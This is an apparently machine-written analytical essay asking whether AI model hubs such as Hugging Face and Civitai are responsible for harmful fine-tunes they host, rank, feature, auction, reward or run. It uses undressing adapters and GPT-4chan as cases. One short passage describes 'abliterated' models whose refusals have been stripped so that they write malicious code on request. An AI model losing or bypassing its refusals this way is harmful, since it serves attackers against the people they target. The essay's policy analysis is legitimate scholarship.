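# Are AI model hubs responsible for the dangerous fine-tunes they rank and feature?

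## What model hubs are and how dangerous fine-tunes reach them

A model hub is a website where people upload AI models for others to find, download or run. The best known is Hugging Face, which takes models for text, images, speech and most other tasks. Civitai, a younger site, specialises in image generators. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call such sites "model marketplaces" and treat uploading by outsiders as their key feature. Midjourney, a popular image generator, is not a hub by that definition, because its customers can send it prompts but cannot easily download its models or add their own versions.

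Model hubs grew out of sites where programmers shared code, such as SourceForge (1999) and GitHub (2008). Algorithmia, an early hub, opened in 2013 and took a fee whenever someone queried an algorithm that an outside developer had uploaded. Hugging Face began in 2016 as a chatbot company, switched to hosting other people's models, and by the early 2020s had become the machine learning platform researchers and companies used most.

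### What people upload

A model consists mostly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. A base model is a general model that others can build on, such as Meta's Llama for text or Stable Diffusion for images. Building one takes so much data and computing that few organisations do it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further on a smaller, narrower set of examples to change its behaviour. The new version is called a fine-tune. Many fine-tunes are useful. In August 2023 the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face included a speech-recognition model that a Brazilian PhD student had fine-tuned from one of Facebook's.

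GPT-4chan, which Gorwa and Veale use as their opening case, came about in the same way. In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, took an open language model called GPT-J and trained it further on a published dataset of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He set the model to post on the board, where it posted over 30,000 messages, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Visitors could download it with a single click or try it in a "playground" hosted by the hub. A graduate student who fed it harmless tweets got a racial slur on the first attempt. On the third, it replied to a sentence about climate change with a conspiracy theory about Jews.

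A full fine-tune like Kilcher's is as large as the model it came from. An adapter is far smaller, and this is the main reason why one person can make one cheaply. The common kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Inside a model the weights sit in large grids, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers in all. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every one of them. LoRA training leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a full-sized grid of corrections, and the model then runs with

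W′ = W + BA

in place of W. Together B and A hold 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer than W. (The 8 is the "rank". Whoever trains the adapter chooses it, and a higher rank allows finer corrections at the price of a bigger file.) A language model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 14 gigabytes. An adapter that shrank every matrix in the same proportion would fill about 55 megabytes, roughly the space of a dozen phone photographs.

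Adapters are cheap to make because the base model's developer has already paid to teach the model what bodies, rooms and lighting look like, or how sentences and computer programs are put together. The adapter's maker needs only examples of the one thing to add, such as a face, a drawing style or a pose, and can often train the adapter on a single consumer graphics card. Hubs have made this even easier. By 2023 Hugging Face offered a paid service, AutoTrain, that let customers train and deploy a model by uploading a dataset, without writing code. To use an adapter, the user has to load it on top of a compatible base model, and the same hub often hosts both.

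### Who controls what

Take an adapter that makes an image model undress the people in photographs. Five parties stand between the base model and the harm.

The base model developer chose the original training data and safeguards and decided to publish the weights. It can attach licence conditions to them but cannot recall the copies. The uploader picked the examples, trained the adapter, named it and wrote the page that advertises it, and is the one party who can hardly avoid knowing what it is for. The hub did not train the adapter, but it controls almost everything between upload and download, including whether the file stays up, whether the hub's computers will run it, and which visitors come across it without looking for it. The user supplies a photograph of the person to undress and decides whether to keep the resulting image or send it round a school. The victim, the person in the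 photograph, controls none of this. She may never have heard of the hub, and may learn that the adapter exists only when the pictures reach her.

These roles can overlap. Kilcher both uploaded and used GPT-4chan. A hub can also be a developer, and so can its owner, which will soon matter for the largest hub.

### The size of the hubs, and the sale of the largest

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that the hub had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Three years earlier Gorwa and Veale had counted just over 300,000 model repositories, so the catalogue has grown about tenfold. With so many models, the way the hub sorts them strongly affects which ones a visitor sees.

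Gorwa and Veale listed eleven hubs in November 2023, including GitHub, Replicate, Tensor.art and Google's Kaggle. Eight let visitors run models as well as download them, and five gave uploaders some way to earn from their work. Civitai did both, and its uploaders could earn through "bounties". Hugging Face let visitors run models but had no scheme for paying the people who made them. Its income comes mainly from cloud services, such as managed hosting and private versions of the hub for companies (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*).

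Estrada (2026) put that income at roughly $150 million a year, which makes the price about 86 times revenue, and concluded that Nvidia was paying for the hub's position at the centre of open-source AI. That position offers both information and distribution. Naveen Chhabra, a Forrester analyst quoted by Deutscher, pointed out that Nvidia will be able to see which models are trending weeks before the technology press does. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The sale still needs regulators' clearance. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had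 given an assurance that the November turnover in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed the sale.

Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that developers would choose their own models, frameworks, clouds and computing platforms, that the hub would support open models "from every model builder", and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep their promises, lists three commitments from the company's filing with the US securities regulator: the platform will stay open, people can keep uploading and downloading what they choose, and it will keep supporting rival chipmakers.

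None of these commitments covers ranking, search or featuring. Huang also wrote that Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there, so it will own a list on which its own products compete. The hub could move those products up the default ranking without breaking any of the commitments as worded. The closest thing to a promise about ranking is Delangue's remark, reported in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026), that the aim is to run an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia. He did not explain what neutrality would mean for a ranked list. An analyst writing for SiliconANGLE said to watch whether the Hugging Face team keeps independent decision rights over hub policy. The commitments do not mention dangerous fine-tunes either. Read literally, the promise that people can upload and download whatever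 they choose would forbid taking such models down, though Nvidia can hardly have meant that.

### Four kinds of harm

Most of the argument over what hubs should host concerns four harms. The first is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people who did not agree to them, whether made by a camera or a model. Examples include the undressing adapter and an adapter that teaches an image model one actress's face so that users can put her in pornography. The second is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which in some countries legally includes computer-generated pictures. UK law, for instance, covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like indecent photographs of a child.

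The third is help with cyberattacks, which arises mostly with text models. An uncensored, or abliterated, model is one that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The alteration need not add any knowledge, but the model will now write malicious code when asked. The fourth, copyright infringement, covers models that reproduce protected works or characters, and sometimes models trained on such works without permission.

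Gorwa and Veale found versions of these problems on different kinds of sites. Civitai was dealing with large amounts of copyright-infringing material and sexual images of real people, while GitHub had to decide what to do about hacking tools and deepfake software. Some victims are also better able to complain than others. A film studio has lawyers who search for its characters, but a teenager whose photo has been altered to make her look nude has nobody searching on her behalf, and the target of a cyberattack will seldom find out which model, if any, the attacker used.

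### Content or tool

Rules for moderating posts assume that a moderator can judge an item by looking at it. Gorwa and Veale argue that models undermine this assumption, because a model both contains content and is an open-ended tool.

A model can contain some of its training data in a fairly literal sense. Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the same words. By this test, GPT-J, the base model for GPT-4chan, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale see little difference between hosting a model and hosting the material it has memorised when that material is easy to extract. Few people would argue that a compressed file should be treated differently from the original when everyone knows how to unpack it. If the law did treat them differently, people could freely share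 CSAM by wrapping it in a model.

They find a harder problem in what they call semantic reconstruction, where the output matches nothing in the training data but reproduces its substance, such as a picture in an artist's exact style, a voice saying words its owner never said, or a biography assembled from scattered facts. Whether this is illegal depends on the law in question, and courts have not yet settled how similar an output must be to infringe copyright. The hub often cannot see the training data, so it may learn what a model contains only after thousands of people have started using it.

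Models raise a different difficulty because they are tools. An offensive picture upsets the people who see it, but a model can keep producing such pictures inside someone's automated system, outside the hub. A capable user can also do harm with a general-purpose model that wasn't built for it. But models have good uses too. When Hugging Face acted against GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool", and a model that talks like 4chan could help researchers build hate speech detectors. Security professionals make a similar case for keeping hacking software available.

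Adapters show how awkward the mixture is in practice. One that reproduces a particular actress's face is close to being content, since she is identifiable, her name is probably on the page, and she can ask the hub to remove it. An undressing adapter depicts nobody in particular. Its victims are whoever the users have photographs of, and most of them are unknown at the time of upload. Hosts usually handle posts through notice and takedown, removing an item after someone complains about it, which requires the complainant to identify the item. A girl whose classmates have used an undressing adapter on her photo can point to the resulting picture on a phone or in a group chat, but she will rarely know which adapter made it or which hub the adapter came from. A hub that waits for victims' notices will therefore hear least about the tools that hurt the most people.

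### Storing and promoting

Three days after GPT-4chan appeared on Hugging Face, Delangue wrote on the model's discussion page that he did not support the experiment. He was willing to let the model stay if Kilcher added clearer warnings and switched off the playground and one-click deployment. People who knew how to run the model themselves could still have downloaded it, but the hub would have stopped running it for everyone else. Delangue's staff later blocked all access to the model, though the company had no content policy covering such a case at the time.

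Delangue's compromise rested on the view that storing a model file is different from putting the model into people's hands. Ranking and featuring raise the same issue. People disagree about how much this difference should matter, and both sides have serious reasons.

A model's ranking does not change the file, but it can affect who finds it. Among three million models, a place near the top may be the only way a casual visitor would come across a particular one. Ranking matters less when someone badly wants an undressing adapter, since they will probably search until they find one, or when an uploader sends people straight to the file, as Kilcher did from his YouTube channel. An automatic ranking by downloads does not reflect the hub's opinion of any model, but the hub does the ranking itself, unlike the training or the prompting. In its documentation, Hugging Face says its *Models* page has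 "attributes that make exploring and using models as easy as possible". If the company takes credit for helping people find a speech recogniser, it is difficult for it to claim that it merely stores a model that undresses schoolgirls.

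## Listing what the hub did, from storage to paid promotion

Delangue distinguished storing a model from running it when he offered to keep GPT-4chan online without its playground. Hubs also make models searchable, label them, sort them and feature a few on the front page. Civitai has also sold prominent positions and let users offer rewards for new models. A hub can do any of these without the others, so anyone judging a hub has to find out which it did for the model in question.

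The table lists eight acts, beginning with storage, which involves the hub least and serves as the baseline. The other seven are acts of curation.

| Act | Who decides | What the hub must know | Does the hub earn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | The uploader, unless the hub refuses the file | Nothing about what the model does | Not directly |
| Indexing for search | The hub designs the search, and the uploader supplies most of the words | The words on the model's page, which software can read | No |
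| Tagging | Usually the uploader, sometimes staff or software | Nothing if the uploader tags; what the model is for if staff do | No |
| Ranking by popularity | The hub picks the formula, and users supply the likes and downloads | Only the counts | Indirectly, through visitors |
| Featuring | Staff | Enough to prefer this model to others | Indirectly |
| Selling placement | The highest bidders, within the hub's rules | Only the bids | Yes |
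| Rewarding creation | Whoever offers the reward, through a scheme the hub designs | What the buyer wants, if anyone reads the request | Yes, if it sells the currency |
| Running the model | The hub chooses what to load, and the user chooses the input | How to load the file | Often |

Hubs don't necessarily know more about the models they promote in the ways listed further down the table. A staff member who picks a model for the front page has presumably looked at it, but a hub that auctions the same spot needs to know only who bid most. What a hub did and what it knew therefore have to be checked separately.

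Suppose a user uploads an undressing adapter for a popular image-editing model. Someone who loads both and supplies a photograph of a clothed woman gets back the same face and pose with a naked body that the model has invented. At first the hub only stores the file. Then the uploader tags it, enough visitors like it that it trends, and staff feature it. Later somebody buys it a prominent slot, and finally the hub runs it on its own machines, so a visitor needs only a browser and a photograph. This sequence is hypothetical, but Hugging Face or Civitai has offered each of these stages for models in general.

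### Storing and indexing

A hub can store the adapter without anyone there knowing what it does. Opening the file would not help much, since it contains only numbers. The hub still decides whether to accept it, though. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a reprint of Civitai's weekly updates, the site began refusing copies of another creator's model in October. A hub can apply a rule like that by comparing files, without knowing what any of them does. Civitai already lets outside developers look up a model by its file hash, a short code computed from the file's contents.

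Until the hub indexes the adapter, people need a link to reach it. On Hugging Face, the uploader describes a model in a "model card", a text file that opens with structured fields such as language, licence and task. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes the cards as "essential for discoverability". For adapters, the most important field names the base model. Once the uploader fills it in, the hub's software works out how the two are related, and visitors can list every adapter made for that base model. Someone looking for an ordinary image editor can then use one filter to find the adapter that makes it undress people.

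The uploader supplies the text, but the hub's staff decide how search uses it. Hugging Face recently replaced its main search box and promised in its *Changelog* to improve the matching of results in the following weeks. In November 2026 Civitai began letting visitors search its images by what they show instead of by the prompts that produced them, so its software must have analysed the images themselves. If the adapter's sample pictures are on the site, the hub has information about them that was not needed for earlier searches.

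### What a tag does

Uploaders attach most tags. On Hugging Face they can invent any tag, and visitors can filter the catalogue by it. In the worked case, the uploader chooses a few words that describe undressing and adds "not-for-all-audiences", the hub's own label for violent or sexual material. Visitors who open a page with that label must click "View Content" in a pop-up to continue, but they can turn the pop-up off in their settings.

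In the 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face's staff wrote that they wanted the label to help people "avoid un-requested violent and sexual content". People looking for such content can also use this kind of label to search for it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) reported that a simple search for demos with an adult-content tag brought up working undressing tools. Hugging Face itself uses tags to help people find things. The 2023 newsletter also introduced six tags for ethics-related projects, including "consentful", for work that respects the self-determination of the people it affects.

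The same tag warns some visitors about an adapter and helps others find it, and the hub cannot easily do one without the other. When uploaders tag more honestly, both the warning and the search work better. Removing the tag would not solve the problem, because visitors who want to avoid the adapter would lose the pop-up, while those who want it could still recognize it by its title.

Who attached the adult label matters for judging the hub. In 2023, a person who thought someone else's model needed the label had to propose it and wait for the owner to agree. A Hugging Face staff member, no-mad, did this in *Update ReadMe*, proposing the label for a user's model because its content was "sensitive". Under the company's current content policy, staff may add the label themselves after reviewing a report, according to the clause quoted in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* by ConductAtlas,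 a service that tracks companies' terms. If only the uploader labelled the undressing adapter, nobody at the hub may ever have seen it, but if staff labelled it, somebody there looked at it, decided it was adult material and left it up.

Software can also label models, sometimes without examining them. Civitai now runs two sites on one catalogue. It screens listings for mature content on civitai.com and allows such content on civitai.red. In civitai.red's image generator, a base model whose licence forbids mature content carries an "SFW only" badge, as does anything that uses it. The badge is based on the licence, so it doesn't show what a particular adapter was trained to do.

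Since early November, uploaders have also been able to set a separate title, description and cover for each site, while the files, downloads and reviews stay shared. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content as the uploader types. The check covers the listing rather than the shared file, so a clean page on civitai.com is weak evidence about what the adapter does.

### Ranking by popularity

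Hugging Face's Models page sorts by "Trending" by default, so that is the ranking most casual visitors will see. Some of what goes into the ranking is public. Sylvain Lesage of Hugging Face, who set up a daily public record of the top 20 models, datasets and Spaces (small web applications that run a model in the browser), wrote that the list reflects the likes users gave in the last week. His record also includes total likes and the past month's downloads. Examples in Hugging Face's *Releases* show that the company's command-line tool prints a trending score beside each model.

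The formula behind that score does not seem to be public. When a user asked about it on the company's forum, in *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, another user answered that it was "probably not publicized" and that staff might explain it if they saw the question.

A mid-2026 snapshot of Hugging Face's Models page fits Lesage's account. Several pages into the Trending order, a text-recognition model with 16 likes ranked three places above a version of Meta's Llama 3 with about 4,600, which would be unlikely if total likes decided the order. The same page listed releases from Google and Microsoft alongside a model whose refusals somebody had removed. Each page holds 30 models and the page numbers stop at 100, so a visitor who browses without searching or filtering can reach 3,000 models, about one in every thousand on the site.

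A model can reach Trending without anyone at the hub reviewing it. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached first place in under 18 hours, with files that installed a password stealer on Windows computers. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, counted 667 likes, 657 of them from accounts whose names followed two patterns that looked automatically generated (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Lesage had warned that people might fake likes, and Hugging Face's policy forbids manipulating them, according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. An undressing adapter could also reach Trending without staff review, through real enthusiasm or bought likes, so a place there is poor evidence that staff knew about it.

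People at the hub, however, deliberately choose the ranking method. The default order for Spaces has changed at least twice. When Hugging Face replaced "most recent" with "trending", a forum user complained in *Trending* that experimental work would now lose out to well-funded projects with more likes. By June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin found, the default in the image-editing category was "relevance". The name doesn't explain what is measured, but presumably the hub's software compares Spaces on something besides popularity, since likes don't measure relevance. A more recent snapshot of Hugging Face's Spaces landing page shows a tool advertised as making explicit videos from the visitor's own pictures, listed between a catalogue of AI-generated characters and an ordinary image editor.

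Civitai's popularity order is called "Hot". Since 30 October 2026, when a visitor sorts by Hot and picks a base model, the site has listed Civitai's official checkpoints (complete model files, as opposed to adapters) for that model first, then everything else in the usual order. Nvidia could do the same for its own models on Hugging Face without changing any like counts.

### Pushing a model down

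Staff can also lower a model's ranking. In the 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face said that if the community flagged a model as high risk, it would consider reducing the model's visibility in the trending tab and in feeds, asking the owner to control who may download it, asking the owner to make it private, or disabling access. The content policy still includes the power over ranking as "Unranking the Content", a phrase that ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) quotes from a version captured in August. The clause contains only those three words, so it is not clear whether an unranked model drops to a lower place or disappears from the list.

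An invented formula shows how much the difference matters. It is not a guess at Hugging Face's own. Let

score = v × (likes this week + downloads this week ÷ 1,000)

where v is 1 for an ordinary model and something lower for a model that staff have penalised. The undressing adapter collects 240 likes and 60,000 downloads in a week, so it scores 240 + 60 = 300. Suppose that scores on this hub thin out regularly, so that the model in place r scores 3,000 ÷ r. The top model then scores 3,000 and the tenth scores 300, which puts the adapter tenth, on the first page of 30.

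If staff set v at 0.1, the adapter's score falls to 30 and it drops to place 3,000 ÷ 30 = 100, on the fourth page. With v at 0.01, it would be in 1,000th place, on page 34. To push it past page 100, staff would have to set v below 1/300, which would be little different from taking it off the list.

Filtering by tag undoes much of this demotion. Suppose the adapter shares a tag with 39 other models, and the most popular of those scores 20. The adapter still scores 30 after the first penalty, so it comes first when a visitor filters by that tag. If staff had penalised all 40 equally, their order would not have changed. The penalty hides the adapter from people who are only browsing, but people who filter by the tag because they want to undress somebody still see it first.

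Civitai took a step of this kind in 2025, under pressure from the companies that process its customers' card payments. It stopped people earning from content with the likeness of real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This takes more knowledge than ranking does, because staff or software must first identify the models that depict real people. Civitai went on to ban such models in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A penalty based on likeness would in any case have missed the undressing adapter, which depicts nobody in particular.

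### Featuring, and selling the spot

Featuring means putting a model somewhere prominent, either because staff chose it or because someone paid. Hugging Face has featured staff choices. In the spring of 2024, a staff account, hysts, updated a project called *spaces-of-the-week* several times a month. Staff have to look at candidates, if only briefly, to choose among them, so if they put the undressing adapter in a list like that, the hub could hardly claim not to have known what the adapter was for.

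Civitai began auctioning model slots to users, who bid in Buzz, the site's virtual currency. The first version offered 40 slots a day for checkpoints and separate ones for LoRAs. The top three bids earned gold, silver and bronze status with extra prominence, and anyone who made pictures with a winning checkpoint got 20% off. Civitai launched the auction while also trying to run every checkpoint on the site, which its hardware could not handle. It withdrew both and went back for a while to popular models "chosen by Civitai staff".

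Civitai then brought back the auction in the form described in its *Checkpoint Coverage Update*. Each week, it adds the 200 checkpoints with the highest bids to its image generator for the following week and also features them prominently, so one winning bid buys two of the eight acts. LoRAs have a daily auction, and the winners appear in the "Featured Models" block on the homepage.

The undressing adapter would enter the daily auction, where any user may bid on it, whether or not they made it. Civitai sets two conditions for the homepage, "PG, no POI". PG means suitable for a general audience, and POI ("person of interest") is Civitai's term for a real, identifiable person. The adapter meets the second condition, but whether it meets the first may depend on how the uploader has illustrated the page. Somebody or some program has to apply these conditions, which weakens any claim that the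 hub sells homepage places without checking what goes in them.

Visitors will probably take a model under the heading "Featured Models" for a recommendation, but a bidder bought the place. Civitai has been revising this sort of label elsewhere. Until November 2026, the contest at the top of its contests page was labeled "Paid Placement". The page now explains that the contest is there because it has the biggest prize pool.

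Civitai's article about the auctions is undated, and its weekly notes from 24 October to 20 November 2026 contain nothing about them, so the terms may have changed. Hugging Face's homepage shows no sign that the company sells places in its lists.

### Paying people to make models

Civitai users can request a new model by posting a bounty, in which they describe what they want, perhaps a style, a composition or a particular person, and offer Buzz for the best model. Users can buy Buzz with real money, as 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* explained when the feature was new. Many of the early requests were for celebrities and influencers, nearly all of them women, and at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

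A hub that only stores an adapter can have trouble telling what its maker intended. With a bounty, the buyer writes the purpose on the hub's site before anyone starts training. If a user had posted a bounty for the undressing adapter, Civitai could have read the request and refused it before the tool existed. Bounties were still running in November 2026, when Civitai fixed a fault in editing entries.

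That same month Civitai began letting users hire creators directly to make something to order, such as a LoRA. Civitai holds the buyer's Buzz until the buyer accepts the work, then releases it to the creator 48 hours later. It currently charges no fee for commissions, but it can still profit from them because it sells Buzz.

Makers also earn when other people use their models. Civitai announced in *Creator Compensation* that 25% of all Buzz spent on its generator would go to the creators of the models involved. If a user spends 100 Buzz on pictures, the creators share 25 and Civitai keeps 75, from which it pays for the computing. A user who adds the preset 25% tip pays 125, and the creators get 50. Civitai said that creators would soon be able to sell their Buzz back to the site for money. Under those terms, the maker of the undressing adapter would earn Buzz from every picture users made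 with it on Civitai's generator, and Civitai would keep the larger share.

Civitai also divides its Buzz currency by colour. It said users could spend Blue Buzz on both of its sites, but only on safe-for-work material, and Green Buzz only on the cleaner site. It called Yellow Buzz, for use on the adult site, "the wild west currency". Civitai has since rearranged the sites, but its November notes still refer to Green Buzz. Because it keeps a separate currency for the adult site, Civitai should be able to estimate how much it earns there.

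### Running the model

Hosted inference, in which the hub runs a model on its own or rented computers, removes the last practical obstacle for the user. A person can use the undressing adapter by supplying only a photograph, without needing a suitable graphics card or having to download and set up the base model and the adapter.

On Hugging Face, the uploader helps to set this up by filling in the model card's task field, which determines the input box shown on the model's page and the Hugging Face service that handles the request. For most purposes, though, an uploader builds a Space. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe Spaces as free, one-click demos, and they note that Hugging Face hosts and powers the undressing tools they found there. Hugging Face earns money directly from some Spaces by renting graphics processors to their owners from $0.60 an hour, or $14.40 for a full day on the cheapest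 one. It pays for the computing on free Spaces itself, and that is hard to describe as mere storage.

Civitai charges the user in Buzz and sends the work to whichever of several computing providers can do it. It also decides which models the generator will load, whether those are the 200 checkpoints that won the auction, the ones staff picked when the first auction failed, or the base models it always keeps available. Civitai can refuse to load an adapter on top of these and still leave the file up for download, much as Delangue proposed for GPT-4chan.

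When the hub runs the adapter for users, which it can do without understanding it, the photograph and the instruction pass through computers that the hub owns or rents, and the finished picture comes back the same way. The hub therefore has the victim's picture before the harm happens and could check what the user has asked for. It never sees whom users undress if they download the adapter and run it at home.

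## What the hub knew: its written rules and its enforcement record

Under nearly every test, a hub's responsibility depends on both what it did and what its staff knew, and a hub can rank, sell or run an adapter without anyone there understanding it. Most people would judge a hub that featured an undressing adapter by mistake less harshly than one whose staff had read the description and featured it anyway. The law often draws a similar distinction. A safe harbour, which protects a host from liability for what its users upload, usually stops applying if the host knows of a particular unlawful item and leaves it up. Courts may also hold a company to constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known even if nobody there did.

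It also matters whether staff knew about a specific adapter, such as the one a schoolboy downloaded, or only that their site held many adapters for making fake nudes. General knowledge is much easier to prove, but a hub can respond by asking which file it was supposed to remove.

Outsiders cannot read a hub's internal messages, so they have to infer what it knew from indirect evidence. Its written rules are evidence of which dangers the company had considered. User reports and journalists' questions can establish when somebody told the hub about a model. Staff tags and past removals are better evidence, because somebody at the hub has probably looked at the model.

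According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone who reports a repository (the folder that holds a model, dataset or Space) gives a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and the site then opens a public discussion. The company promises on that page that its moderators will review reported comments, but makes no such promise about reported repositories. However, Hugging Face wrote in its 2023 newsletter that it monitors the discussion boards, so a complaint there is good, though not conclusive, evidence that staff knew. Public reporting is hard on victims, because a woman who manages to identify the adapter used to make fake nude images of her has to complain on its maker's page, unless she knows that the company also takes reports by email.

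### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face's August 2022 policy, published after the GPT-4chan episode, gave some guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited feedback. A rewrite in June 2023 put everything under one list of restrictions. According to Gorwa and Veale, staff would now consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face called consent a core value and said it wanted users and repository authors to settle their conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

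The version in force in October 2026 is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* reproduces its bans on sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent" and on any sexual content involving minors. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* lists its bans on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Clear violations are "subject to immediate action". Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other content as the technology changes. Under terms it added after Australian pressure, uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that their files could help make child abuse or pro-terror material.

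Staff may remove a file, disable access to it, unrank it, or suspend the account behind it. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, according to ConductAtlas. The policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering a complaint.

A fake nude of a classmate is plainly sexual content made without her consent, but the policy doesn't specify whether the undressing adapter that produced it is also banned. Transformer, a news publication about AI, treats tools for making deepfake pornography as clear violations. 404 Media, however, pointed out that nothing in the policy explicitly forbids models that recreate real people, and that such models produce sexual content only if somebody uses them that way. The August 2023 list came closer to a ban, since it restricted content published without the explicit consent of the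 people represented.

GitHub's rules close this gap. They ban any project built for making non-consensual intimate imagery with AI tools, and any project that so much as suggests doing so, and GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed. An adapter openly labeled as an undressing tool would break that rule before anybody used it.

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove content at its "sole discretion" if it has a concern, so it could not argue that it lacked the right to act. The same terms make uploaders "solely responsible" for what they post. That assigns responsibility between the company and its users, but the person in the photograph never agreed to those terms.

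### Civitai's rules

Civitai began with almost no moderation. In January 2023 its staff told users on Reddit that they had copied the site's terms from standard hosting terms and that "none of us are lawyers". By mid-2023 the site had detailed rules, which banned images of child abuse and any mature or suggestive portrayal of real people. Clothing in images of real people had to meet a "conservative high school dress code".

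Civitai ran every uploaded image through Amazon's image-analysis software. If a model was marked as representing a real person or a minor, a human moderator was supposed to review new images made with it before they appeared on the site. Gorwa and Veale noticed that the marking seemed to depend on the uploader. Someone making pornography of a former girlfriend has no reason to mark the model.

In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to pictures that users generated on the site. Since May 2025 a much simpler rule has banned every model or image based on a real person, whatever the person is wearing. Like any rule about likeness, it doesn't cover the undressing adapter, but it does cover pictures of real people made with the adapter if users post them on Civitai.

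### Early removals

Hubs were removing undressing tools before Hugging Face had a content policy. In 2019 a program called DeepNude, which replaced the clothes in photographs of women with invented naked bodies, appeared on GitHub. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, others uploaded copies, and GitHub quickly disabled those users had flagged. Yet Gorwa and Veale found several copies apparently still online in autumn 2023. By then GitHub's staff had known for four years what the tool did and had decided it broke their rules, but it is harder to say what they knew about each later copy.

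GPT-4chan is the easiest case. Hugging Face's chief executive discussed it on the model's page before staff blocked it, so the company knew about the model and acted on that knowledge.

A more awkward case came in 2023, when Hugging Face removed two user-built models that could make Xi Jinping, China's president, sing anything, but left up models that did essentially the same for Joe Biden, then the US president. It removed the first, "XiJinPing_Singing", after a request dated 22 August 2023, which it published with parts blacked out. It removed the second, named after Winnie-the-Pooh, without publishing any request. Staff relied on a clause in the licence of the underlying singing software that prohibited "religious and political activities". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder removed one of the models and added that impersonation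 without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms.

Both of the company's reasons also applied to Biden. Perhaps staff treated the two presidents differently because China had recently blocked the site, or perhaps someone complained about Xi and nobody complained about Biden. The missing request for the Winnie-the-Pooh model doesn't settle this, because a complaint could have come privately. The episode does show that staff could open a model's page, work out whom it imitated, trace the licence of one of its components and remove the model on that ground. After 404 Media's article, they also had public notice of the Biden models.

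### What payment companies changed at Civitai

Civitai's largest removal began on 22 May 2025. Its *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove all models and images of real people, "regardless of context or rating", including fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai said the change was a condition for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners" and had to be complete within the week.

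Civitai's card payment processor stopped serving it on 23 May because it was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content, according to LA Weekly. Civitai also cited the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images that President Trump had signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also reported on the pressures on the company. In July, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a rival hub, Tensor.Art, had "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment processors.

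Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the announcement. It's hard to believe that the site couldn't have recognised them before. Almost all the deleted models on the researchers' list were named after female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of Civitai and Hugging Face, also identified deepfake models from the information on their public pages, including models of Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Either hub could have run a similar search.

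Civitai had prohibited sexual portrayals of real people since 2023, so it already knew of the danger in 2025. That year, it newly risked losing the ability to take payments if it kept its models of real people. Civitai wrote that it had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content" and hoped to bring some back once it had a way to verify consent.

The figure of 50,000 covers more than models used for abuse, because Civitai banned everything based on a real person, including models that nobody had used for pornography. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire. A deletion shows that Civitai could tell the model represented someone real, but not that Civitai knew users were abusing it.

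### Generic names and explicit ones

Users had started copying the banned models before Civitai removed them. In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the copies on Hugging Face. Many had names like "LORA" or "Test model", and visitors could not tell from their pages whom they depicted.

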